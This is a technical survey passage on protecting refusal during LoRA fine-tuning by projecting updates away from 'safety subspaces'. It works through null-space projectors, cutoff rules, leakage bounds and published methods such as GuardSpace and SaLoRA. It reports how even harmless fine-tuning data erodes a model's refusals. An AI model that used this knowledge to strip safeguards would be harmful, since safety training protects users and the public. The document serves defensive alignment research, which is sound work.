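# Choosing the rank and layers of safety subspace constraints in fine-tuning, and what they cost

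## How fine-tuning weakens refusal and how a protected subspace limits it

Safety subspace constraints are methods for fine-tuning a language model without undoing its safety training. They identify directions inside the model's layers that matter when it handles harmful requests, and stop the new training from changing the model along those directions. Users must choose how many directions to protect and in which layers. The model may stop refusing harmful requests if they protect too few directions, or fail to learn the new task if they protect too many.

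A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself teach it to refuse requests. Developers then add safety training, usually through instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns to produce answers that human raters prefer. After this training, the model declines to help with tasks such as building a weapon, a behaviour called refusal. Refusal is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do.

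Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as maths problems or conversation summaries, to make the answers in the dataset more probable. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this with fewer computing resources. A weight matrix W turns a layer's input vector into an output vector. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out by r and A is r by d_in, where r is the adapter rank. The experiments in this section use ranks from 8 to 128. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

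### Harmless data can erode refusal

The fine-tuning objective doesn't reward refusal, and refusal can weaken even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two models for one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, then gave each 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

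Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, retrained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and the share of unsafe replies to harmful prompts rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The training was harsh enough that the model also lost more than 13 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so some of the increase in unsafe replies may reflect general damage. With LoRA, the unsafe share was 2.4% after 100 examples, below the starting point, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000.

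Other LoRA experiments fall between these extremes. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) found that unsafe replies from Llama-2-chat-7B rose from 0% to 23.7% after training on Alpaca with adapter rank 16, and to 31.7% with rank 32. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller rise in the same model, from 2.4% to 8.8%, after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness also rose substantially in models of up to 32 billion parameters after one pass over Dolly, another harmless instruction dataset.

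Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusal. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tuned four models on five harmless datasets with several LoRA settings. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes over the data, then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as harmful as they started, and only the smallest model, with one billion parameters, ended more harmful on average. How much safety a constraint can preserve therefore depends on the model, the data and when training stops.

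After fine-tuning, the model still seems able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *DataShield* (2026) finds that after Llama3-8B is tuned on harmless data, harmful and harmless prompts remain clearly separable inside the model, but the model is more compliant. Guo and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but a signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. After the 100-example run, ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of unsafe replies back to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had lost the distinction.

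Li and colleagues conclude instead that fine-tuning changes the features behind refusal. They trained a simple classifier to detect harmful exchanges from the original model's internal states, and its accuracy dropped by more than 10% at each layer after LoRA fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible, since a classifier fitted to the old positions will fail when the features move, even if they are still easy to tell apart.

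It is puzzling that harmless training affects these features at all. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that, in a space of n parameters, a random update puts only about d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d directions. For ten directions among a million parameters, that is one part in 100,000, so by chance alone a harmless update should miss a small safety subspace almost completely.

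Real updates are not random, however. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary prompts also activate the weights that matter for safety, so the training signal overlaps with them from the first step. Springer and colleagues argue that even a first step with no overlap gives little protection, because the curvature of the training loss turns later updates towards the directions that affect safety. Under their assumptions, the decline in safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If either argument is right, fine-tuning methods should remove the overlap deliberately.

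### Removing a direction from an update

When a model processes a prompt, each weight matrix receives a vector of d_in numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). To find the directions the model uses on harmful requests, one runs a few hundred harmful prompts through it before fine-tuning and stacks the input vectors of a given matrix as the columns of a new matrix, X.

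The singular value decomposition then writes X as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are directions of length one, all perpendicular to each other. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, largest first, and each measures how strongly the recorded activations extend along the matching direction. Suppose we keep only the first k columns of U. The product UUᵀ picks out the part of any vector that lies in those k directions, and the projector

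P = I − UUᵀ

returns the rest (I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing). Fine-tuning then uses W + BAP in place of W + BA.

Three dimensions are enough to see it work. Take a layer with three inputs and one output, with W = (1, 1, 1), and let two recorded harmful activations be (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0). Both point the same way, so the decomposition finds one direction, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a singular value of about 11.2; the other singular value is zero. The projector is

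P = [0.64, −0.48, 0; −0.48, 0.36, 0; 0, 0, 1],

with semicolons between the rows. Now suppose that training wants to add the update BA = (2, 1, 3). Its component along u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Taking away 2u leaves BAP = (0.8, −0.6, 3).

| Input to the layer | Output before tuning | With W + BA | With W + BAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harmful prompt (3, 4, 0) | 7 | 17 | 7 |
| Recorded harmful prompt (6, 8, 0) | 14 | 34 | 14 |
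| Prompt from the new task (1, 0, 2) | 3 | 11 | 9.8 |
| Harmful prompt not in the recording (3, 4, 1) | 8 | 21 | 11 |

On the recorded prompts, the projected update contributes 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so the output does not change. The same holds in any number of dimensions. If U covers every direction in X, then UUᵀX = X, so PX = 0 and (W + BAP)X = WX, whatever values B and A take during training. The projector confines the update to the null space of X, the directions along which X has no component. If every trained matrix has such a projector, each layer produces the same activations as before on these prompts, so the next layer receives the inputs its own projector was built for, and the guarantee holds through the whole model.

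The prompt in the last row of the table has a component outside the recorded direction, so its output still changes from 8 to 11. This remaining change on harmful prompts is called leakage. It also occurs when k is too small to cover X, and in practice choosing k means deciding which singular values are small enough to ignore.

Springer and colleagues object more broadly that null-space projection is among the defences that deal only with the start of training, while the danger comes from how the training path bends later. The algebra above partly answers this, since a projector that stays in place throughout training keeps the protected component at zero however the path bends. But it can't ensure that the directions chosen before training are still the ones that matter afterwards.

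### Where the protected directions come from

Methods take their safety subspace from one of four places.

- **Layer inputs.** Zhang and colleagues use the activations that harmful prompts send into each matrix, as in the example, in a method named GuardSpace.
- **Layer outputs.** Li and colleagues decompose WX instead, recorded on harmful prompts together with safe replies, and place the projector on the output side, which keeps the adapter from writing into those directions but leaves it free to change the output in others.
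- **The weight difference between aligned and base models.** Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the aligned one and so need no harmful prompts, while *CSULoRA* (2026) draws directions from the same difference on both the input and the output side.
- **Safety gradients.** These are the weight changes that training on refusals would call for; *Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that they lie in a low-rank subspace, and *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes from the task's gradient the component along the safety gradient whenever the two conflict.

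GuardSpace and Safe LoRA use a safety subspace in opposite ways. In GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues keep the fine-tuning update out of the subspace. In Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues define the subspace by the weight difference between the aligned and base models. Where an update strays too far from this subspace, they project it back on and discard what lies outside. A larger subspace therefore restricts training more in GuardSpace and less in Safe LoRA.

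### What to choose and what to measure

The protected rank, k, is the number of dimensions that fine-tuning may not disturb. It is easy to confuse with the adapter rank, r, the number of dimensions the fine-tuning update may use. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues held k at 32 while training adapters of rank 16, 32 and 64.

The user also chooses the layers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32, and some researchers report that a contiguous band of them is mainly responsible for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Each layer has seven large weight matrices, or modules. Four (query, key, value and output) are in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and three (gate, up and down) are in the MLP, which processes each token separately. A projector could therefore go in 224 places. Hsu and colleagues put adapters only on the query and value modules,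 which left most of those places unused.

The harmful score, one of three measurements used to evaluate a choice of rank and layers, is the share of responses to harmful prompts that a judge, usually another language model, marks unsafe. Some papers instead count the replies that contain no refusal phrase, which is usually called the attack success rate. The two can disagree, and judges make mistakes. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned a model on multiple-choice questions, it began to answer harmful prompts with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A model can therefore get a high harmful score because it has lost the ability to answer.

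Task accuracy is the fine-tuned model's score on held-out examples of the task it was tuned for. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often one with an alarming word, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Without measuring over-refusal, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. A common test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

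The measurements trade off against each other because the new task can't use a protected direction either. In the table, the target for the task prompt (1, 0, 2) was an output increase of 8, but the actual increase was 6.8. If the task had depended entirely on inputs along u, the layer could have learned nothing about it. With k directions protected, each row of the update has only d_in − k dimensions left. This limits learning only slightly if ordinary tasks hardly use the protected directions, but much more if they rely on them.

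Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give reason to expect that protecting a safety subspace will also reduce task performance. They fine-tuned models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed from the update the leading directions of the weight difference between the aligned and base models. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and accuracy more slowly, so targeting the supposed safety directions had no benefit. This result counts most directly against subspaces taken from weight differences. But harmful and helpful prompts also occupied overlapping regions in the models' activations, which suggests that ordinary tasks depend on some of the same directions recorded on harmful prompts.

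## Turning a spectrum into a number of protected dimensions

In the three-input example above, the recorded harmful activations lay on one line, so there was only one direction to protect. Real activations spread over thousands of directions, much more along some than others, so choosing the protected rank, k, requires a rule.

Most rules start from the matrix C = XXᵀ. With X = UΣVᵀ as before, C = UΣ²Uᵀ, so the eigenvectors of C are the columns u₁, u₂, … of U, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the squared singular values of X. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all recorded activations along its eigenvector. The ordered eigenvalues form the spectrum, and their sum is the total energy.

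The examples below use a layer with six inputs and eigenvalues 60, 25, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 100.

### Where to cut

An energy cutoff protects the fewest leading directions that hold a set share η of the total energy. With d inputs, k is the smallest number for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ η.

In the example, the running totals are 60, 85, 93, 97, 99 and 100%. A cutoff of 90% protects three directions, 95% protects four and 99% protects five. The rule comes from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. Gradient projection memory, which Saha, Garg and Roy introduced in 2021, uses an energy threshold to pick the leading activation directions of old tasks, then removes those directions from later gradients.

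This rule is easy to get wrong in code because most libraries return singular values, and the formula needs their squares. The singular values here are about 7.7, 5, 2.8, 2, 1.4 and 1. If a user sums them without squaring, a 90% cutoff protects five directions instead of three, and a 95% cutoff protects all six, leaving none to train.

An eigenvalue cutoff protects each direction uᵢ whose eigenvalue λᵢ exceeds a threshold τ. In the example layer, τ = 5 protects three directions and τ = 3 protects four. However, eigenvalues grow with the amount of data. Ten times as many similar tokens would give eigenvalues of 600, 250, 80, 40, 20 and 10, and τ = 5 would then protect all six directions. Dividing C by the number of tokens fixes this, but some layers have larger activations than others, so the same τ can still protect many directions in one layer and few in another.

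A relative threshold, λᵢ > ρλ₁, avoids both problems. In the example, ρ = 0.05 puts the cutoff at 3, regardless of how many tokens the user records.

Two earlier methods, which Zhang and colleagues cite for the idea of a null space, use eigenvalue cutoffs. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method for editing facts in language models, uses an absolute cutoff. Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method for continual learning, leaves a direction free if its eigenvalue is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one. With a multiple of 5, the directions with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 stay free, so k is 3. This rule fails if the smallest eigenvalue is zero or just rounding error, because the cutoff is then negligible too.

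The simplest rule is to fix k in advance, as Li and colleagues do in their method, SaLoRA. Each row of the update then loses exactly k dimensions in every layer, but the share of energy protected varies. Three directions hold 93% of the energy in the example layer but would hold only half in a layer with six equal eigenvalues. An energy cutoff guarantees a minimum share, but it can require protecting too many dimensions. In the layer with equal eigenvalues, five directions hold 83% of the energy, so a 90% cutoff would protect all six and stop the layer from learning at all.

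Another option is to shrink the update along each direction by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of choosing a cutoff. The reason to do this is clearer once you know how much of the update a hard cutoff lets through.

### How much leakage a cut allows

Let D be the update BA and P the projector that removes the first k directions. The projected update DP changes the layer's output on the recorded prompts by DPX. The squared Frobenius norm ‖DPX‖², which is the sum of the squared entries of DPX, measures the total leakage over all recorded tokens.

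The directions uᵢ are perpendicular, and across the recording the coefficients along one direction are uncorrelated with those along any other. The cross terms therefore vanish, and the leakage is a plain sum over the unprotected directions:

‖DPX‖² = λₖ₊₁‖Duₖ₊₁‖² + … + λ_d‖Du_d‖².

None of these eigenvalues is larger than λₖ₊₁, and the terms ‖Duᵢ‖² add up to at most ‖D‖². So

‖DPX‖² ≤ λₖ₊₁‖D‖².

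The squared output change is at most the squared size of the update times the largest eigenvalue left unprotected. The bound is tight, since an update entirely along uₖ₊₁ reaches it.

We can get a less pessimistic estimate by assuming the update points in a random direction. Its squared length then spreads evenly, on average, over the six inputs, so the expected leakage is ‖D‖² times the sum of the unprotected eigenvalues, divided by six.

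| Energy cutoff | Protected rank k | Worst-case leakage | Average leakage, random update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 60 ‖D‖² | 16.7 ‖D‖² |
| 90% | 3 | 4 ‖D‖² | 1.2 ‖D‖² |
| 95% | 4 | 2 ‖D‖² | 0.5 ‖D‖² |
| 99% | 5 | 1 ‖D‖² | 0.2 ‖D‖² |

The two kinds of cutoff control different columns of this table. An energy cutoff of 95% guarantees that a random update leaks at most 5% of what it would leak without protection. An eigenvalue cutoff limits the worst case directly. Since trained updates aren't random, planning for the worst case seems safer. A user who prefers an energy cutoff can still check λₖ₊₁ afterwards.

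The bound covers only one layer and assumes that the inputs are the recorded ones. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer's output, the next layer receives a different input, and its original weights pass the change on even where the projector blocks the new update. For an unrecorded harmful prompt x, the corresponding bound is ‖D‖²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x outside the protected subspace. The spectrum of X doesn't determine the length of Px. A small change within the bound could still affect behaviour a lot if it lies along a direction that later layers use to determine whether the model refuses.

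Zhang and colleagues measured something close to total leakage for GuardSpace. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 180 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset they had not used to build the projector, before and after training on GSM8K, and measured how far the model's internal representations moved. The average distance was 9.71 with ordinary LoRA and 1.74 with GuardSpace, so about 18% of the shift remained on prompts outside the recording.

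### A large average can use up the energy budget

Suppose every recorded activation consists of a common average μ plus a deviation that differs from token to token. With N tokens, and S as the covariance of the deviations around the average,

C = Nμμᵀ + NS.

The first term has a single direction, μ, with eigenvalue N times the squared length of μ. If this average is long compared with the deviations, its direction can hold nearly all the energy. Statisticians normally subtract the average before computing a covariance, but Zhang and colleagues don't subtract it before computing XXᵀ, and Li and colleagues don't subtract it before decomposing their layer outputs.

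In the example, if the average lies along the first direction and raises its eigenvalue from 60 to 960, that direction holds 96% of the new total of 1,000. A 95% cutoff then protects one direction instead of four, although the prompts differ from each other as much as before. With that cutoff, the worst-case leakage rises from 2‖D‖² to 25‖D‖². A 99% cutoff protects three directions instead of five. The one direction certain to be protected may also have little to do with harm, since harmless prompts could share the same average.

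A threshold relative to λ₁ fails in the same way, because ρ = 0.05 now sets the cutoff at 48 and only one direction exceeds it. An absolute threshold of 3 still protects four directions. A fixed rank of 32 also works fairly well, because the average can take up only one of the 32 dimensions.

The average μ still has to be protected after it is subtracted, because an update that can act along μ shifts the output on every recorded prompt by Dμ. The guarantee from the first section, PX = 0, therefore holds only if μ is in the protected subspace. The sensible fix is to always protect μ and apply the energy cutoff to what is left after subtracting it. In the example, this brings k back to four at 95%, because the average lies along a direction that the cutoff selects anyway.

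### GuardSpace and the meaning of zero

Zhang and colleagues build their projector with the strictest possible eigenvalue cutoff. For each weight matrix they:

1. record X on harmful prompts, 520 by default;
2. compute C = XXᵀ and its eigenvectors;
3. discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is not zero, and put the remaining ones into a matrix Q̂;
4. set P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ and train the adapter as BAP.

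Their proof is short. If a direction e has eigenvalue zero, then eᵀXXᵀe = 0. This expression is the squared length of Xᵀe, so Xᵀe is also zero, which means that no recorded activation has a component along e. Hence PX = 0, as the guarantee requires.

In the six-input example, none of the eigenvalues is zero, so the rule would protect all six directions. P would then be the zero matrix, and the adapter could not change the layer.

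We should expect the same in a real model. X has one row per input dimension and one column per recorded token. When there are fewer tokens than dimensions, the number of zero eigenvalues is at least the difference. Once there are more tokens than dimensions, an eigenvalue is zero only if every activation has exactly zero component along the same direction, which is unlikely with thousands of different activations. Most modules in Llama-2-7B take 4,096 inputs. With 520 prompts, eight tokens per prompt exceed that number, and an ordinary one-sentence request is longer. The MLP down projection takes 11,008 inputs, which 22 tokens per prompt exceed. Even when an eigenvalue should be exactly zero, rounding error usually makes a computer return a tiny nonzero number.

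Any working implementation therefore needs a tolerance below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. Zhang and colleagues don't give one. The formulas in the final version, published at ICLR 2026, refer to zero eigenvalues, and the only hint of a tolerance is the label "≈ 0" beside the eigenvalues in the overview diagram.

The projector was not the zero matrix, since Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13% to 28% with GuardSpace. A zero projector would have kept the adapters from changing the model, and accuracy would have stayed at 13%. Accuracy also stayed between 26.8% and 28.2% as Zhang and colleagues increased the number of harmful prompts from 120 to 520. Under a literal reading of the formula, each additional independent token would have removed one more free dimension until none were left. Either the recorded activations occupied fewer dimensions than the layer has, or small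 eigenvalues counted as zero. The second seems more likely, and it would make GuardSpace an ordinary eigenvalue cutoff with an unstated threshold. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose that threshold, although the formula does not appear to require one. For the example layer, a tolerance of 1.5 gives k = 5 and a tolerance of 5 gives k = 3.

The other half of GuardSpace is a nonzero initialization of the adapter. Zhang and colleagues decompose the product WC, freeze the components with large singular values as relevant to safety, and build the initial B and A from the 128 components with the smallest. This 128 is the adapter rank, r, not k. They subtract the initial BAP from the frozen weights to keep the model's behaviour unchanged at the start.

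Recovering W from WC requires the inverse of C, which exists only if no eigenvalue is zero. When C has no inverse, Zhang and colleagues add a positive amount to its diagonal, and repeat this until the computed inverse is accurate enough. This raises every eigenvalue above zero, so the adjusted matrix has no null space. The projector is useful only if there is a null space, so an implementation must build it from the original C.

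### SaLoRA's fixed number of output directions

For SaLoRA's output-side projector, Li and colleagues record WX on roughly 300 harmful prompts and collect its top r_s left singular vectors in a matrix U_C. Their name for r_s is the safety rank; it plays the role of k. The fixed safety module is

C_S = I − U_C U_Cᵀ,

and the layer multiplies the adapter's output by it, which gives C_S BA in place of BA.

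They arrive at this by trying to make the adapter's contribution on harmful prompts perpendicular to the original model's outputs on those prompts. The adapter's final values are unknown before training, so they minimise the size of C_S WX, which doesn't depend on those values. The minimum is at C_S = 0, which is perfectly safe but, as they point out, makes the adapter useless. They therefore require C_S to remove exactly r_s directions. In any of these methods, a criterion that measures only safety will always favour a larger k, so the limit has to come from somewhere else.

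Their derivation also shows that r_s controls an upper bound on the overlap between the change and the original outputs. This bound is the size of the change times the largest singular value of WX that the module leaves out. If the six numbers of the running example were the squared singular values of WX, that largest omitted value would be 2 (the square root of 4) for r_s = 3 and 1 for r_s = 5.

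That guarantee is weaker than the leakage bound because it limits the overlap, not the change itself. Suppose a layer has two outputs and its outputs on harmful prompts all lie along (1, 0). With r_s = 1, SaLoRA still lets the adapter turn an output of (3, 0) into (3, 5). The original component is intact, but the next layer receives a very different vector. A projector on the input side that covered those prompts would have kept the output at (3, 0). The difference matters only if later layers use more than the protected component when they process a harmful request. Li and colleagues assume that the most important safety features lie in a low-rank space, which can't be confirmed from the algebra.

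The safety module also alters the gradients that reach B and A, which Li and colleagues say makes training harder. To compensate, they initialise the adapter from the new task. They record the layer's outputs on a small sample of the fine-tuning data, take the top r singular vectors, where r is the adapter rank, and initialise B within their span. This spectrum is separate from the one SaLoRA uses to decide what the adapter must avoid.

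With a fixed rank, the amount of recorded data doesn't change k, but it does affect how well the chosen directions represent harmful prompts in general. *CSULoRA* compares its method with SaLoRA using a safety rank of 32 and 64 safety samples, about a fifth as many samples as Li and colleagues recorded. The smaller sample may partly explain SaLoRA's results in that comparison.

### Shrinking instead of cutting

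A hard cut treats neighbouring directions very differently. At 95%, the example layer blocks the direction with eigenvalue 4 completely and leaves the direction with eigenvalue 2 alone. The usual way to soften this is to look for an update that stays close to the trained one, D₀, while paying a penalty for changing the output on harmful prompts:

minimise ‖D − D₀‖² + (1/τ)‖DX‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives D = D₀(I + C/τ)⁻¹, which multiplies the component along uᵢ by τ/(τ + λᵢ). With τ = 4, the six factors are 0.06, 0.14, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.80. The worst-case leakage is (τ/4)‖D₀‖², which equals ‖D₀‖² here. A hard cut has to protect k = 5 directions to match this, which leaves the layer only one direction in which to learn.

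But training can undo the shrinking. If the factor along some direction is 0.06, the optimiser can learn a component about sixteen times larger and get the same result as it would without shrinking. It can't compensate this way for a projector, whose factor is exactly zero. Soft attenuation is therefore most useful after training has finished, or together with a limit on the size of the update.

*CSULoRA* applies its correction after training. Like Safe LoRA, it favours changes inside a subspace taken from V, the difference between the aligned and base weights. It finds the leading left and right singular vectors that hold 95% of the energy of V. To save time it approximates these with a randomised algorithm. The left vectors span a subspace of outputs and the right ones a subspace of inputs, with projectors P_L and P_R. These split the trained update D₀ into four blocks:

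- P_L D₀ P_R, which lies inside both subspaces;
- P_L D₀(I − P_R), inside the output subspace only;
- (I − P_L)D₀ P_R, inside the input subspace only;
- (I − P_L)D₀(I − P_R), outside both.

The first block stays as it is, on the assumption that changes along the directions of the original alignment are safe. For each of the others, *CSULoRA* minimises the distance from the trained block plus a penalty p times the block's own energy. The blocks are perpendicular to each other, so each can be solved separately, and the answer is to multiply the block by 1/(1 + p). The penalty is

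p = E_block / (E_inside + 0.05 E_total),

where E stands for energy, again the sum of squared entries, and E_inside is the energy of the first block. The term with 0.05 prevents the denominator from vanishing when the update has almost nothing inside both subspaces.

Suppose an update has total energy 100, with 1 inside both subspaces, 9 in each of the two mixed blocks and 81 outside both. A random update would split this way if each subspace covered a tenth of its dimensions. The denominator of the penalty p is 1 + 5 = 6, so the mixed blocks have p = 1.5 and keep 40% of their size, while the block outside both has p = 13.5 and keeps about 7%. The penalty is at most 20, reached when all the energy is in a single block other than the first, so every block keeps at least 1/21 of its size, or just under 5%.

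These penalties depend only on how the energy divides among the blocks. Doubling the whole update changes none of the factors, so the user doesn't have to tune a threshold for each layer. But the formula accounts for a component's size and not its harmfulness, so a small harmful component outside the subspace would pass nearly unchanged if the rest of the update lay inside.

As with Safe LoRA, a larger subspace restricts the update less, so raising the energy cutoff weakens the correction. If 60, 25, 8, 4, 2 and 1 were the squared singular values of V in a layer with six inputs and six outputs, an update spread evenly over all directions would get these factors:

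| Energy cutoff | Directions in each subspace | Factor for the two mixed blocks | Factor for the block outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 4 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

In the last two rows, the block with no connection to the alignment directions unexpectedly keeps more of its size than the blocks with half a connection, only because it has less energy. In large layers where the subspaces cover only a small share of the dimensions, the blocks follow the expected order, as in the previous example.

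Finally, the corrected update has to fit back into an adapter of rank r. Rescaling the blocks separately can raise the rank to as much as 2r, so *CSULoRA* keeps only the r largest singular components. The error is the sum of the squared dropped singular values. This truncation acts on the whole update, so it can slightly alter even the block that the optimisation left unchanged.

### How concentrated safety gradients are

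All these rules work best if a few directions hold most of the energy. *Safety at One Shot* measures this for safety gradients. The experiment takes a harmful request with a refusal as the answer, computes the gradient of the training loss for each weight matrix, and adds up the squared singular values. The shares held by the leading directions were:

| Leading directions | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
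|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Twenty directions out of several thousand hold between 86% and 95% of the energy. The table also shows how much the cutoff matters when a spectrum has a long tail. A 95% cutoff selects about 20 directions for Qwen and up to 100 for Llama-2. Raising the cutoff to 99% could multiply the number for Llama-2 by ten, to as many as 1,000. A fixed rank of 32 would cover at least 95% of the energy in Qwen but between 86% and 95% in Llama-2.

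Part of this concentration follows from how gradients are computed. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token, so the rank of a single example's gradient can't exceed the number of tokens in the example. A short request about cooking would also give a concentrated gradient. The table covers only safety gradients, so on its own it can't show that they are more concentrated than the gradients of an ordinary task.

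The directions recur, which is a better sign that they are related to refusal in general. *Safety at One Shot* compares the gradient from a single example with the average gradient over 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, using a score that equals 1 when one set of directions lies entirely within the other. For three general-purpose refusals, the score ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the four models. However, the score rises with the number of directions compared, and it is automatically 1 if either set spans the whole space.

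The figure of 20 directions in this table doesn't justify setting k to 20 for an activation projector. The eigenvalues of C measure how far harmful prompts extend along each input direction, whether or not that direction influences the reply. The gradient weights each token's activation by how sensitive the loss is to the layer's output at that token, so activations that hardly affect the refusal contribute little. The same layer's activation spectrum could be much flatter, and a 95% cutoff on it could protect many more directions. The purpose also differs. *Safety at One Shot* moves an already damaged model along its directions and finds that 20 are enough to restore the original level of safety. This is an easier task than blocking every direction in which training could lead the model away from refusal.

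## What happens when more or fewer dimensions are protected

The rules in the previous section turn a spectrum into a protected rank, k, but the user can't tell from them whether that k will preserve refusal. The direct test is to vary k alone and measure the harmful score and task accuracy at each value. Li and colleagues, in their work on SaLoRA, and Zhang and colleagues, in theirs on GuardSpace, varied related quantities instead of k, such as the adapter rank, r, or the number of recorded prompts.

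### Varying the adapter rank and the number of prompts

Li and colleagues kept SaLoRA's safety rank at 32 and varied only the adapter rank. After SaLoRA training on Alpaca, Llama-2-chat-7B gave unsafe replies to 3.5% of harmful prompts with adapter rank 16 and 4.4% with adapter rank 32. With ordinary LoRA, raising the rank from 16 to 32 increased the unsafe share by eight percentage points. After SaLoRA training on commonsense questions, the model gave unsafe replies to 0%, 1.4% and 0.7% of harmful prompts at adapter ranks 16, 32 and 64, a difference of one or two replies. Average accuracy was 62.9%, 62.3% and 65.7%.

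A larger adapter therefore did little to weaken the protection, which makes sense because the projector removes the same 32 output directions from an update of any rank. But the experiments don't show whether 8 directions would have been enough or 128 would have been safer. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, 32 directions are less than 1% of the total, so a user could protect many more.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA in their setup, where a tenth of the training examples are harmful by default. SaLoRA did worse than every other method they compared, and they left it out of their results. They don't give the safety rank they used. Perhaps 32 output directions are enough when the training data are harmless, but not when some examples teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

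The GuardSpace paper trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 900 from GSM8K and 100 harmful, and varied the number of harmful prompts used to build the projector. The harmful score was 56% with ordinary LoRA. With GuardSpace, it was 24.8% when the projector was built from 120 prompts, and it stayed between 4% and 6% above about 220 prompts.

More prompts could help by adding directions to the protected subspace, which raises k, or by giving a more accurate estimate of directions already in it. Zhang and colleagues don't report k, so their sweep can't separate these effects. A cleaner test would record 520 prompts once and vary only the eigenvalue tolerance. The result supports recording at least 200 to 300 prompts for this model and task, but not any particular k.

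The choice of prompts mattered less than the number. With 520 prompts from each dataset, AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, gave the highest task accuracy, and RealToxicityPrompts gave the lowest harmful score. OR-Bench also worked well. It consists mostly of harmless requests that sound harmful, with a smaller toxic part, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which part they used.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the adapter rank, r. GuardSpace builds its initial adapter from the r components of the weights that matter least on harmful prompts. The harmful score stayed low for r between 128 and 512 but rose sharply at 1,024. They suggest that an adapter this large starts to include components that refusal depends on.

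Another of their experiments weakens this explanation. They deleted up to 1,024 of the same components without any training, and the attack success rate on AdvBench stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%. The model could evidently refuse without these components, so the harm at r = 1,024 seems to come from training them. But the prompts used for the decomposition also came from AdvBench, so the deletion may do more damage on prompts unlike those in AdvBench.

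The rise could also come from leakage on harmful prompts that were not in the recording, because a larger adapter has more ways to change whatever the projector does not constrain.

### Varying the size of a weight-difference subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues varied the size of the subspace over almost its whole range in five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they took the leading output-side singular directions of the weight difference between the aligned and base versions. They repeated the analysis with base models they had trained only on safe answers, to isolate safety from the other effects of alignment training.

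They set the number of directions to 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.99 of the smaller side of each weight matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that gives 40, 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 or 4,055 directions. Even the smallest of these is larger than SaLoRA's 32.

They trained all the weights without a constraint and projected the update afterwards, unlike SaLoRA and GuardSpace. The projection either kept only the part of the update inside the subspace or removed that part. As matched controls, they used the same number of singular directions picked at random from the weight difference, and the leading directions of a random matrix.

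In the first experiment, each model was trained separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful examples, and only the part of each update inside the subspace was kept. The share of the update's energy that remained grew in proportion to the number of directions in the subspace. This share was about the same for alignment directions and random ones, and for the maths and harmful updates, so neither update was concentrated in the supposed safety directions.

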